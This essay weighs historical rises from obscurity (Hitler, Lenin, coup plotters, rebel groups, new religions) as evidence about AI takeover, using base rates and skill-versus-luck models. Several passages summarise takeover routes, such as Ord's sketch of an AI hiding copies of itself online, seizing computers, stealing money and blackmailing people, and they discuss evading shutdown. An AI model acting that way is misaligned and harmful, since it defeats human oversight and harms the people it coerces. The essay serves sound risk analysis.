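# Rises from Obscurity to Great Power as Evidence about AI

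## The argument from people who rose from nothing

In a rise from obscurity, a person or small group with no notable wealth, office or following comes to control a state, a mass movement or a great fortune. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence cite such rises to argue that if a person could start with almost nothing and gain great power, then perhaps a machine more capable than any human could do the same.

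Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for laypeople, contains a well-known version of the argument. A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human, and Alexander compares humanity's position before such a mind with that of lions before humans. He then raises an objection to his own comparison. Human civilization can do what it likes with lions, but one unarmed person in the middle of a pride gets killed, so why should a single program in a single computer fare any better? Alexander replies that the program, unlike the person among the lions, would have a civilization around it, with people to talk to and machines to use.

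Alexander supports that reply with two historical figures. Hitler is his example of skill with people. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill and that Hitler used a merely human amount of it "to take over a continent", so we should not expect a far more skilled persuader to do worse. His example of skill with machines is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of the digital currency Bitcoin, who posted the design to an internet forum, kept a store of the currency, and became a multibillionaire once other people adopted it. Alexander calls Hitler a "lower-bound" on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do, and Nakamoto a "lower-bound" on the harm a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do.

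Let *f*(*s*, *c*) be the power an actor ends up with, where *s* is the actor's skill and *c* is everything else, including the times, allies, money and opponents. If extra skill never hurts, then *f*(*s*′, *c*) ≥ *f*(*s*, *c*) whenever *s*′ is greater than *s*, so the less skilled actor's result is a lower bound for the more skilled one's. But this assumes that both actors have the same *c*. Hitler had a human body, a war record and an electorate in the middle of a depression. An AI would have different circumstances, *c*′, better in some ways and worse in others. The bound therefore needs a separate argument that *c*′ is no worse than *c*, or that the extra skill makes up the difference.

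The philosopher Toby Ord drew a similar lesson from Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*. These men won by using "words to convince millions of others" to fight for them, not by personal strength, and Ord concludes that an AI able to do the same would not need robots. In the route he sketches, the AI gets onto the internet, hides thousands of copies of itself, takes over millions of poorly secured computers and uses them to steal money from bank accounts. It could then blackmail, persuade or pay people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things, and together they would give the AI roughly the power of a rich criminal underworld. Ord lists several possible ways to get from there to world power, including self-improvement, new weapons and the manipulation of national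 leaders. No hacker has ever made that jump, but the dictators are included as evidence that people have come at least part of the way.

James Miller's 2026 essay on historical analogies for superintelligence is a much longer exercise of the same kind, with cases from Norman knights to the Bolsheviks. Some of them, such as the East India Company, began with a charter and capital, so they are more relevant to how small groups beat large ones than to how anyone starts from nothing.

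### Five premises

Neither Alexander nor Ord sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need the following:

1. Some people with almost nothing gained great power.
2. Their own abilities explain much of their success.
3. A superhuman AI would have those abilities in greater measure.
4. Whatever else those people needed, an AI could obtain or do without.
5. Those able to stop the AI would not do so in time.

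The conclusion is that an AI starting with little could gain great power.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to establish, because a biography describes a successful person's qualities and actions but cannot by itself show how much they contributed compared with circumstances such as a lost war or a lucky meeting. If circumstances were mostly responsible, giving the AI more ability adds less than the examples suggest.

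Premise 3 depends on what "superhuman" covers. Alexander expects it to cover charm and manipulation as well as mathematics, and warns against picturing AIs as clever but awkward people. Critics who object that intelligence is not the same as power are disputing premises 2 and 3.

Premise 4 addresses the *c* in the formula above. The people who rose from nothing needed followers, money, a legal identity and somewhere to live. An AI would need computers to run on, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Ord tries to show how it might get these through hidden copies and stolen money.

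Premise 5 concerns the incumbents, the people and institutions already in power when an upstart appears. They have usually been much stronger at the start, and upstarts succeeded because the incumbents failed to act, acted too late or chose to help. An AI's incumbents would include the company running it, which can switch it off.

Someone who gave premises 2 to 5 a probability of 80 percent each, and treated them as independent, would be only 41 percent confident that all four hold. But they are probably not independent. A machine that far exceeded human abilities would also find it easier to get resources and avoid notice, so anyone who accepts a very strong form of premise 3 should give premises 4 and 5 higher probabilities.

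Rejecting the argument would not rule out an AI takeover. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes ways an AI could gain power without starting from nothing. Its makers might put it in charge of a large corporation because competitors are doing the same. Or it might officially only give advice, but nobody dares to ignore that advice because it has never been wrong so far. Such an AI would start with the resources of an established organization, so the lives of dictators who began with nothing have little bearing on it.

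### Possible or likely

The word "could" in the conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, there is at least one way an AI might rise from almost nothing to great power. On the strong reading, a capable AI that tried to do so would probably succeed.

A single case like Hitler's supports only the weak reading, that a man without money or position can come to rule a major state. It doesn't show how often such men succeed, because history books would record his career whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in a million. Ten more such cases would not help much in estimating the success rate if nobody had counted the failures.

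The more careful writers use historical cases only to show what is possible. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, concludes from the small expeditions of the conquistadors that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and adds that they prove nothing about AI. Ord infers that a takeover by a much more intelligent entity is possible and calls the whole case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative". Alexander's wording is easier to misread. Alexander's lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders *can* be is a claim about possibility, but Alexander also asks why anyone should *expect* a superintelligence to be less successful than Hitler, which is a question about likelihood. Hitler's success is a poor guide to what his level of skill ordinarily yields, because it is close to the best result any modern demagogue has achieved, and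 other gifted speakers with similar ambitions got nowhere.

The weak reading still refutes the claim that a program with no body, money or army could never become dangerous. Small chances also add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 63 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates this chance, because copies of one AI would tend to fail for the same reasons, and the first failures would alert the incumbents.

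### Base rates and reference classes

To get from the weak reading to the strong one, we need a base rate, which is the share of all attempts of a given kind that succeed. To calculate it, we must first choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to tell us something about its likely outcome.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, explains both ideas through his own embarrassing experience. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, each member wrote down how much longer the team would need, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The expert also rated Kahneman's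 team slightly below average, and it took another eight years to finish.

Kahneman uses the term "baseline prediction" for a forecast based only on the category a case belongs to. In his method, the forecaster starts from this prediction and adjusts it for whatever is special about the case. For an upstart, that means starting with how often people of that kind succeed, then considering how gifted this one is. Readers of stories about rises from obscurity are tempted to start with the gifts instead.

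Choosing the reference class is the hard part. In 1919 Hitler was an embittered veteran, a speaker in a small extremist party and a would-be dictator, and the success rate differs for each of these classes. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman says there is no single right answer and suggests using several classes at once.

The choice of reference class matters even more for AI, and much of the disagreement stems from it. Someone who classes a superhuman AI with "ambitious outsiders" starts with a low rate and adjusts upwards. Someone who classes it under "more intelligent species meets less intelligent one" starts close to certainty, as Alexander does with the lions. A third option is to use the distribution of wealth among people or power among nations, where a single holder rarely has anything close to four fifths of the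 total. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt, largely because such an AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Unlike the lions, human upstarts share at least one feature with the AI scenario, in that a single actor with few resources works its way up inside a society that other people run.

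### What counts as obscurity and as great power

Nobody rises from literally nothing, and the border of obscurity is blurred. The test used here is whether a contemporary would have had any reason, from the person's money, position or supporters, to expect great power. The main kinds of case are these:

- Revolutionaries overthrow an existing order. Lenin was an exile in Zurich at the start of 1917, at the head of a small party, and led Russia's government by November.
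- Usurpers take over an existing throne or office. Basil I came from a peasant family, became the favourite of the Byzantine emperor Michael III and had him murdered in 867.
- Conquerors seize a foreign state. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men.
- Founders of religious movements gather believers. Joseph Smith, a farmer's son with little schooling, founded the Latter-day Saint movement in New York State in 1830.
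- Magnates build fortunes. Andrew Carnegie went to work in a Pennsylvania cotton mill at thirteen and sold his steel company in 1901 for 480 million dollars.

Some people fit more than one description. Hitler attempted a revolution in 1923, failed, and took office by legal appointment ten years later. People who rose from obscurity also gained different kinds of wealth or power. A magnate can hire many people but commands no army, and Nakamoto's billions brought no authority over anyone.

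Even the largest of these prizes falls far short of what most worries writers on AI, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, in a passage that Sotala quotes, as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would confer such an advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort them into those who expect the first builder of a superintelligence to gain it, those who expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence, and those who expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting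 anyone prevail over everyone else.

No one, including people who rose from obscurity, has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so the historical base rate for world domination is zero. Germany, for example, had less than 4 percent of the world's population when Hitler went to war in 1939, and a coalition of other states destroyed his regime within six years.

Sotala also defines a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, and Hitler reached it. Someone who accepts all five premises with Hitler as the model can conclude that an AI could cause a catastrophe of that size. Permanent control of the world takes something more, such as the self-improvement or new weapons in the last stage of Ord's route, and the careers of human upstarts offer no precedent for that.

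## Failed attempts and how rare success is

Most people who tried to seize a state or found a religion failed, and few of them have biographies. Anyone who learns about upstarts from the lives of Lenin and Hitler is studying a very unusual sample. Statisticians call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, or selection on success.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how badly studying only successful cases can mislead. Many scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 for free unions and regular strikes to 4 for banned unions or severe violence, and compared the scores with growth in income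 per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). When Geddes added the slow-growing countries of other regions, the figure fell to 0.07 and the slope became slightly negative, because many governments had repressed workers without getting faster growth. Geddes adds that this simple test can't prove that repression has no effect, because other factors might mask one.

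The same thing can happen with upstarts. Suppose that 900 bold people and 100 cautious ones try to gain power, and that nine of the bold and one of the cautious succeed. The success rate is 1 percent in both groups, but someone who reads only the ten winners' biographies will find that nine of them were bold, and may conclude that boldness helps. Cortés was bold, but so was Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. To show that a winner's abilities explain the victory, as premise 2 of the argument requires, we need some evidence that the losers were less able.

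A sample can be biased toward winners even if nobody picked them on purpose. The East Asian sample was regional, but growth there was unusually high, so it had nearly the same bias as a sample of fast growers. Cases taken from an encyclopedia of political leaders have the same problem, since people who never got near power are not in it.

New religious groups form constantly, and almost all of them stay tiny. The sociologist Rodney Stark's *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* therefore argues that scholars who study typical new groups will discover only "the laws of religious failure", and that they need successful cases to learn how religions rise. This is compatible with Geddes's point, because a sample of only failures is as one-sided as a sample of only winners. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark 1998) describes the task as distinguishing the few groups that succeed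 from the failures, which requires studying both.

### Coups

Coups are probably the best-counted kind of attempt to seize power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses a later version of the data, gives 245 successes out of 491 attempts up to 2024, so the overall rate has hardly changed. Powell and Thyne still maintain the list and announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

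About half of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset succeeded, which is surprisingly high for something so dangerous, but the plotters were hardly obscure. The dataset includes only attempts by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus", so every plotter started with a post in the state and usually with access to soldiers. Plotters can also wait for a good moment and give up if it never comes, so the dataset leaves out the less promising plans.

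Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that the government discovers in time. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers for allegedly planning a coup, but Powell and Thyne excluded the case because nobody had openly tried to take power. They rejected 167 events from earlier lists for this reason, mostly plots and rumours. If all 167 had been real attempts that failed, the success rate would drop to 227 out of 624, or 36 percent. The true rate could be higher than that, because governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for repression, or lower, because some real plots never came to light. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois also records conspiracies in its own coup dataset. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets, whose success rates range from 40 to 51 percent even without conspiracies.

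Albrecht and colleagues also divided 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by who led them. Officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for officers outside it. The division depends more on political position than on rank. For example, Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel and a political outsider when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952. In 1954, still a colonel but now a member of the junta, he pushed aside General Naguib, and the researchers count that as a coup by an insider.

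The insiders' 76.4 percent equals odds of about 3.2 to 1, and the outsiders' 29 percent equals about 0.4 to 1, so the insiders' odds were roughly eight times better. Ability may explain some of this difference, if abler officers are more likely to reach the top. But Nasser was presumably about as able in 1952 as in 1954, and he moved from the outsiders to the insiders by gaining a seat in the government.

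### Rebels, prophets and usurpers

Founders of rebel groups usually start with much less than officers do, and their failures are harder to find. *Introduction* (Lewis 2020), the opening chapter of a book on how insurgencies begin, explains that rebel groups tend to form secretly in remote parts of weak states, and that most studies of how conflicts start use datasets that miss the beginning of the violence. Some groups "fail too early to make an imprint on the historical record" (Lewis 2012, *How Rebellion Begins*). So Lewis tried to trace every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that collapsed almost at once.

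*Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman, 2020), a report of a talk by Lewis, describes 16 Ugandan rebel groups, of which four became "viable" and 12 failed. The bar for viability was low, since a group only had to keep a base in the country for three months with at least 100 fighters. None of the 16 overthrew the government, so their success rate is 25 percent if success means viability and zero if it means taking power. A dataset limited to groups that fought a substantial war might contain only the four viable ones, and a reader would then think that every Ugandan rebel leader managed to build a small army. Because Lewis also had data on the 12 failures, she could look for what set the four apart, and she concluded that it was the support of ethnic kinship networks.

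New religions probably have the lowest success rate, though nobody has a good count. *Oh, Gods!*, a 2002 article in The Atlantic, quotes David Barrett, the editor of a large encyclopedia of world religions, who had identified 9,900 distinct religions and said the number was growing by two or three a day. *Oh, Gods!* also describes some that grew large, such as Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist movement founded in 1930 that had about 18 million members. Barrett's figures are hard to reconcile, because at two or three new religions a day, all 9,900 would have appeared within nine to fourteen years. Either the pace was very recent or a great many religions had vanished without being subtracted from the daily growth figure.

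Stark writes that almost all new religious movements are "doomed to obscurity from the start", and told the Baptist Standard that most fail because they grow so slowly that their founders lose heart. This is easy to believe because, by Stark's estimate, early Christianity needed to grow by only 40 percent per decade to get from about 1,000 members in the year 40 to 6 million in the year 300. A group of twenty growing at that rate would have 55 members after thirty years, and its founder could not know whether it would become a world religion or fail. The Latter-day Saints grew unusually fast even for a successful movement, from six members in April 1830 to 280 by the end of that year.

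Roman and Byzantine usurpers would be a useful addition, but their success rate is difficult to establish. Historians call a general whose troops proclaimed him emperor a usurper if he lost, but often just an emperor if he won. We know of the successful ones because they ruled, but we know of Silbannacus, a third-century claimant, only from a couple of coins, and others presumably died before they could mint any. A rate based on the surviving names would therefore be too high, by an unknown amount.

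| Attempters | What counts as an attempt | What they already held | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite, 1950–2017 (Albrecht and colleagues) | An open, illegal move to replace the head of government | High command or a seat in government | Holding power for ten days | 76.4% |
| All coup plotters, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | An open, illegal move to unseat the head of government | A post in the army or the state | Holding power for seven days | 49.7% |
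| Officers outside the political elite, 1950–2017 (Albrecht and colleagues) | An open, illegal move to replace the head of government | A military post, often with troops | Holding power for ten days | 29% |
| Ugandan rebel groups since 1986 (Merriman) | Forming a rebel group | A few followers and sometimes weapons | Becoming viable | 25% (none took power) |
| New religious movements (Stark) | Founding a group | A doctrine and a few followers | Growing large | Very few; no reliable count |

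Those who held less at the start succeeded less often. The clearest evidence is the gap between the two groups of officers, because Albrecht and colleagues applied the same definitions to both. The other rows differ in what counts as success as well as in starting position. If success meant holding the capital for ten days in every row, the success rate would fall from 29 percent for officers to zero for rebels.

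### One sergeant, several base rates

On 12 April 1980, Samuel Doe, a 28-year-old master sergeant, and a small group of soldiers killed President William Tolbert of Liberia and seized power. Beforehand, what chance would a sensible observer have given Doe of ruling the country?

Suppose that one in a hundred of Liberia's million or so adults wanted to rule it, and that one of them would do so in the next ten years. If we class Doe with all these ambitious people, his chance is one in 10,000. If we class him with founders of armed groups, and use Uganda as a guide, none of the 16 groups succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero, since even at 17 percent all 16 would fail about one time in twenty. If we class him with soldiers outside the political elite who launch a coup, the chance is 29 percent.

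These answers apply at different points in a career, so they conflict less than they appear to. An ambitious person's chance of taking power through a coup is the chance of launching one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If coups were the only route to power, a success rate of one in 10,000 among the ambitious and 29 percent among those who launch a coup would imply that about one ambitious person in 3,000 launches one. Coup datasets omit most ambitious people because they never get that far. Using the coup figures as a base rate for AI therefore assumes that the AI has already passed the stage at which nearly everyone fails.

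### Which class an AI belongs to

Which comparison fits an AI better depends on the scenario. An AI that already runs much of an organization, with staff who act on its instructions, is somewhat like an officer in the political elite. A copy of an AI that has escaped to rented computers, with no accomplices and little money, is closer to the founder of a rebel group.

The rule of using the narrowest class with enough cases doesn't settle which class to use, even for people. Doe's coup belongs both to African coup attempts, which succeeded 51.5 percent of the time in Powell and Thyne's data, and to coup attempts by political outsiders, which succeeded 29 percent of the time. Neither class contains the other, but we can narrow them to attempts by African outsiders, then perhaps to those by sergeants, until too few remain to give a meaningful rate. No past attempter was a machine, so with an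 AI we have to ignore some of its features to get any cases at all. To decide which features we can safely ignore, we need a theory of what makes attempts succeed, and that theory is what people disagreed about in the first place.

Kahneman recommends using several reference classes at once, but people who disagree about which class to use will then disagree about how to weight them. Counting past coups or rebellions can't settle which weights are right. Suppose one class has a success rate of 1 percent and another has 29 percent. Giving three quarters of the weight to the first produces an estimate of 8 percent, while giving three quarters to the second produces 22 percent.

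### When a low base rate matters less

Defenders of the argument can reply that human failure rates have little bearing on AI because it is so unlike a human. Balloonists' failures to cross the Atlantic were similarly a bad guide to the aeroplane's chances, because the aeroplane had engines and didn't need to go where the wind went. Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in 1919, but nobody crossed by balloon until 1978, after many failures.

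At a base rate of one in 10,000, an AI's advantages would have to multiply its odds of success by about 10,000 to give it an even chance, compared with only 2.4 at a base rate of 29 percent. Among coup plotters, being a political insider was associated with a factor of eight. We have no such figure for ability, because Albrecht and colleagues coded the plotters' position and not their talent, and biographies of winners can't be used to estimate it. Even a good figure for people would cover only the range of human ability, and a much larger gap in ability might have a much larger effect.

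I think this reply is reasonable, but if an AI is too different from human upstarts for their failures to count against it, their successes shouldn't count for much in its favour either. Defenders could argue that the successes still count because all the important differences help the AI, but some clearly don't, such as the risk of being switched off, which Lenin didn't face.

The other reply is that an AI could try many times. Two or three new religions a day is about 90,000 in a century, so if one in 10,000 grew large, there would be around nine large new religions per century, even though each founder had almost no chance. But the benefit of many attempts also depends on how a failure affects later ones. A prophet whose group falls apart can usually start another, and the failure does little to hinder other prophets. Coup plotters who fail often end up dead or in prison, and the government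 may then purge their friends. Copies of an AI would be more like the plotters, since one failure could get them all shut down.

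## Separating luck from skill in extreme success

Counting the failures shows how rare success is, but it doesn't explain why one particular person succeeded. Napoleon was born into the minor nobility of Corsica and crowned himself emperor of the French at 35. People with careers that extreme are usually less exceptional in ability than in success, and the gap is wider in contests that depend more on luck.

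*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) explains that baseball analysts estimate a team's skill by adding 74 imaginary games to its record, half won and half lost. A team with 100 wins and 62 losses then has 137 wins and 99 losses. That is a winning rate of 58.1 percent, equal to 94 wins in a full season, so about six of the 100 wins were probably luck. A team that has won its only game would have 38 wins out of 75, or 50.7 percent, which is barely above average. Most upstarts rise only once, so judging their skill is like judging a team by a single game, although a very big one.

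### A model with skill and luck

Suppose that

outcome = *r* × skill + √(1 − *r*²) × luck,

where skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. "Luck" covers everything except skill, including accidents, family and the state of the country. The outcome then also has an SD of 1, and *r*² is the share of its variance that skill explains.

A one-in-a-million outcome is about 4.75 standard deviations (SD) above average. Among people with an outcome of *x* SD, the average skill is *r* × *x* SD, where *r* is the correlation between skill and outcome. If skill explains 10 percent of the variance in outcomes, *r* is 0.316, and the average winner is about 1.5 SD above average in skill. About one person in 15 is at least that skilled. If skill explains 50 percent, the average winner is about 3.4 SD above average, a level that about one person in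 2,600 reaches. In the 10 percent case, about 6 percent of winners are more than 3 SD above average in skill, and another 6 percent are below average.

| | Skill explains 10% | Skill explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected skill of a one-in-a-million winner | 1.5 SD | 3.4 SD |
| Expected luck of that winner | 4.5 SD | 3.4 SD |
| An average entrant's chance of such an outcome | 1 in 3.6 million | about 1 in 100 billion |
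| Chance for an entrant 4.75 SD above average in skill | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 41 |
| Chance for an entrant 6 SD above average in skill | 1 in 760 | about 1 in 4 |

The fourth row is roughly the chance that the most skilled person in a million reaches the top. Even when skill explains half the variance, that person usually doesn't. The economist Robert Frank likewise argues in *Success and Luck*, discussed in Commonweal, that the winner of a large contest is very likely to be highly talented but very unlikely to be the most talented. The most talented entrant is only slightly ahead of many others, and one of them will probably have better luck.

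Nobody has measured *r*² for rises from obscurity. Statistical tests of leaders in office and measurements of elites' cognitive ability give some hints, but the values of 10 and 50 percent used here are only illustrations.

### Turning the model round

So far the model weakens the argument from upstarts, because a dictator's career is poor evidence of extraordinary ability. But the model also implies that a large enough advantage in skill makes extreme success much more likely. In a contest where skill explains only 10 percent of the variance among people, an AI whose skill is 6 SD above the human average would reach the one-in-a-million outcome about once in 760 tries, nearly 5,000 times as often as an average person. The chance of at least one success in a thousand independent tries would be 1 − (1 − 1/760)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 73 percent. So someone can believe that most human upstarts were mainly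 lucky and still worry about a much more skilled machine.

The 73 percent depends on several assumptions, and all of them could be wrong.

The model is linear, so each extra SD of skill adds the same amount however skilled the entrant already is. Only about one person in a billion is 6 SD above average, so we have practically no data at that level and none beyond it. Skill may stop helping at some point, because the remaining obstacles are things like a lack of soldiers. If skill above 3 SD didn't help, the AI's chance per try would drop to about one in 33,000, and its chance of at least one success in a thousand tries would be only about 3 percent. The model could also underestimate the AI's chances, if great skill opened up routes that no human can take, such as designing new weapons.

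The calculation also assumes that the AI's luck is as good on average as a person's, although its circumstances may be worse. If its average luck were 1 SD worse, its chance per try would again be about one in 33,000.

Copies of one AI would also share much of their luck. If all thousand copies shared half the variance in luck, the chance of at least one success would fall from 73 to about 17 percent. If they shared all of it, a thousand copies would be no more likely to produce a success than one copy.

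An AI that makes its attempts one after another has to survive each failure to try again. If each failure had a 1 percent chance of ending the series, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 12 percent. Making all the attempts at once would avoid this problem, but they would be more likely to fail together because of the same bad luck.

### How small leads grow

The model gives everyone a single draw of luck, but in a real career early luck also affects later success, because winning attracts money, followers and attention that make the next win easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

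We can't rerun the Russian Revolution to see how often Lenin wins, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments with about 7,000 people in each. According to their supplement, each experiment randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The second experiment made popularity more conspicuous by listing the most downloaded songs first.

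The measure of a song's quality was its share of downloads in the independent group. In all eight worlds of each experiment, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the other songs could have almost any result.

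*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) reanalysed the data from the second experiment and found that quality explained 31 percent of the variance in the songs' final market shares, between the two values in the table above. Salganik and his colleagues thought that social influence was probably far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, so quality may explain even less there. Politics has cumulative advantage too, since people prefer to join a movement that looks likely to win, but nobody knows whether the effect is stronger or weaker than in music.

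In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and popular ones unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs overcame the bad start in the long run, though merely good ones did not.

### The talent-versus-luck simulation

A well-known simulation of careers seems to go further and suggest that talent hardly matters at the top. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) gave 1,000 simulated people 10 units of capital each and a talent between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1. For 40 simulated years, 500 lucky and unlucky events moved at random among them. An unlucky event halved a person's capital, and a lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to that person's talent.

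In a typical run, the richest agent ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. The richest agent had a talent above 0.8 in only 3 of 100 runs.

Highly talented agents still won slightly more than their share, since only 2.3 percent of a normal population is more than 2 SD above average. The curve that Pluchino and his colleagues fitted to the winners of 10,000 runs implies that about 7 percent of winners were that talented, or three times their share. The most talented agents also finished with about 63 units on average, compared with 33 for agents of average talent. Pluchino and his colleagues acknowledge that a talented individual has better chances than a mediocre one, and that mediocre people fill the top because there are so many more of them.

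The more serious objection is that the result follows from the assumptions. An average agent exploits 60 percent of its lucky events, and one who is 2 SD above average exploits 80 percent. In the typical run, agents have between zero and ten lucky events, each of which can double their capital. Talent doesn't help them find opportunities or avoid disasters. With these rules, luck was bound to dominate. *The Role of Luck in Life is Still Misunderstood* objects that the only evidence for the model's realism is its realistic distribution of wealth, which its rules for capital growth would have produced anyway. *talent versus luck story so far* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the simulation. The person who made the attempt concluded that talent does have an effect but that the original sample was too small to show it.

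The original team later helped to trace the source of the inequality. In *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model*, Challet, Pluchino and colleagues (2019) removed the unlucky events and still got a few very rich agents and many poor ones. Even when every agent had the same talent, some became far richer than others, because gains multiply and some agents get more chances. A vast fortune is therefore possible without unusual talent, but the simulation doesn't show how many real fortunes arose that way.

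Challet and his colleagues compare the case of equal talent to a competition that admits only the very best. If all the contestants are about equally good, luck must decide most of the outcome. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a real example from the organization theorist James March, who studied the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. The superintendents had passed so many rounds of selection that their later promotions and dismissals looked almost random.

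This matters for AI because the share of variance in outcomes that skill explains depends on who is competing. Olympic sprint finalists are so closely matched that the start and the wind may decide the race, but a motorcycle would beat them every time.

### When the very top is less impressive

In the simple model, a better outcome always indicates at least slightly more skill on average. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2012 that the top performers may instead be less skilled on average than those just below them. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, explains the version of their model with cumulative advantage. Agents of varying skill make repeated attempts, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled agents succeed most of the time anyway, so they gain little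 from this boost. Moderately skilled agents can gain a lot, and there are many more of them, so the few who are lucky early on take many of the top places.

Extreme success can indicate less skill than moderate success only if luck matters more for some people than for others, so that an extreme result suggests an unusual amount of luck. Suppose half of all entrants work in a steady field, where luck has the same SD as skill, and half in a wild field, where its SD is five times as large. Let each outcome be the sum of skill and luck, measured in SDs of skill. Expected skill is 0.63 SD for an entrant with an outcome of 2.5 but only 0.23 SD for one with an outcome of 6, because almost everyone with the higher outcome comes from the wild field. A country in a revolution or after a lost war is a wild field, so we should be more careful about inferring genius from a rise to power there than from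 a long career in a stable bureaucracy.

Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern from an earlier study of 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak only between 40th and 45th place, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects. Liu and Tsay also describe another model of March's, in which many firms compete to come first. The winner tends to be the firm whose results vary most, even if its average is poor. In politics, that would favour people who take wild gambles.

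### What would show skill

The best evidence of skill is a second success in new circumstances, where the luck behind the first no longer helps. In the model where skill accounts for 10 percent of the variance, a one-in-a-million winner who started again from scratch would on average finish only about half an SD above the mean. Someone who succeeded at this level twice, with independent luck, would have an expected skill of 2.7 SD above the mean instead of 1.5, and a third success would raise it to 3.8. Few upstarts provide this kind of evidence, because people who have taken over a state rarely give it up to start again in another.

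Success by a method stated beforehand is also good evidence of skill. Once somebody has won, we can explain the victory by almost any of their habits, but a plan written in advance can't be fitted to the result. Lenin is a partial example. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), he called for a small, disciplined party of professional revolutionaries, and he took power with one in 1917. But in January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, so he hadn't foreseen the opportunity. To know how much credit the method deserves, we would also have to count the parties that used it and failed.

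A general's winning streak is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because a victorious general usually gets more troops and better officers. Suppose that one general in twenty is outstanding and wins 70 percent of battles, while the others win 50 percent. If earlier wins gave no advantage in later battles, ten wins in a row would raise the probability that a general is outstanding from 5 to 60 percent. But suppose that after the first win, an outstanding general wins 85 percent of battles and an ordinary one 80 percent. The same ten wins then raise the probability to only 11 percent, because an ordinary general with that army would have won most of the battles too.

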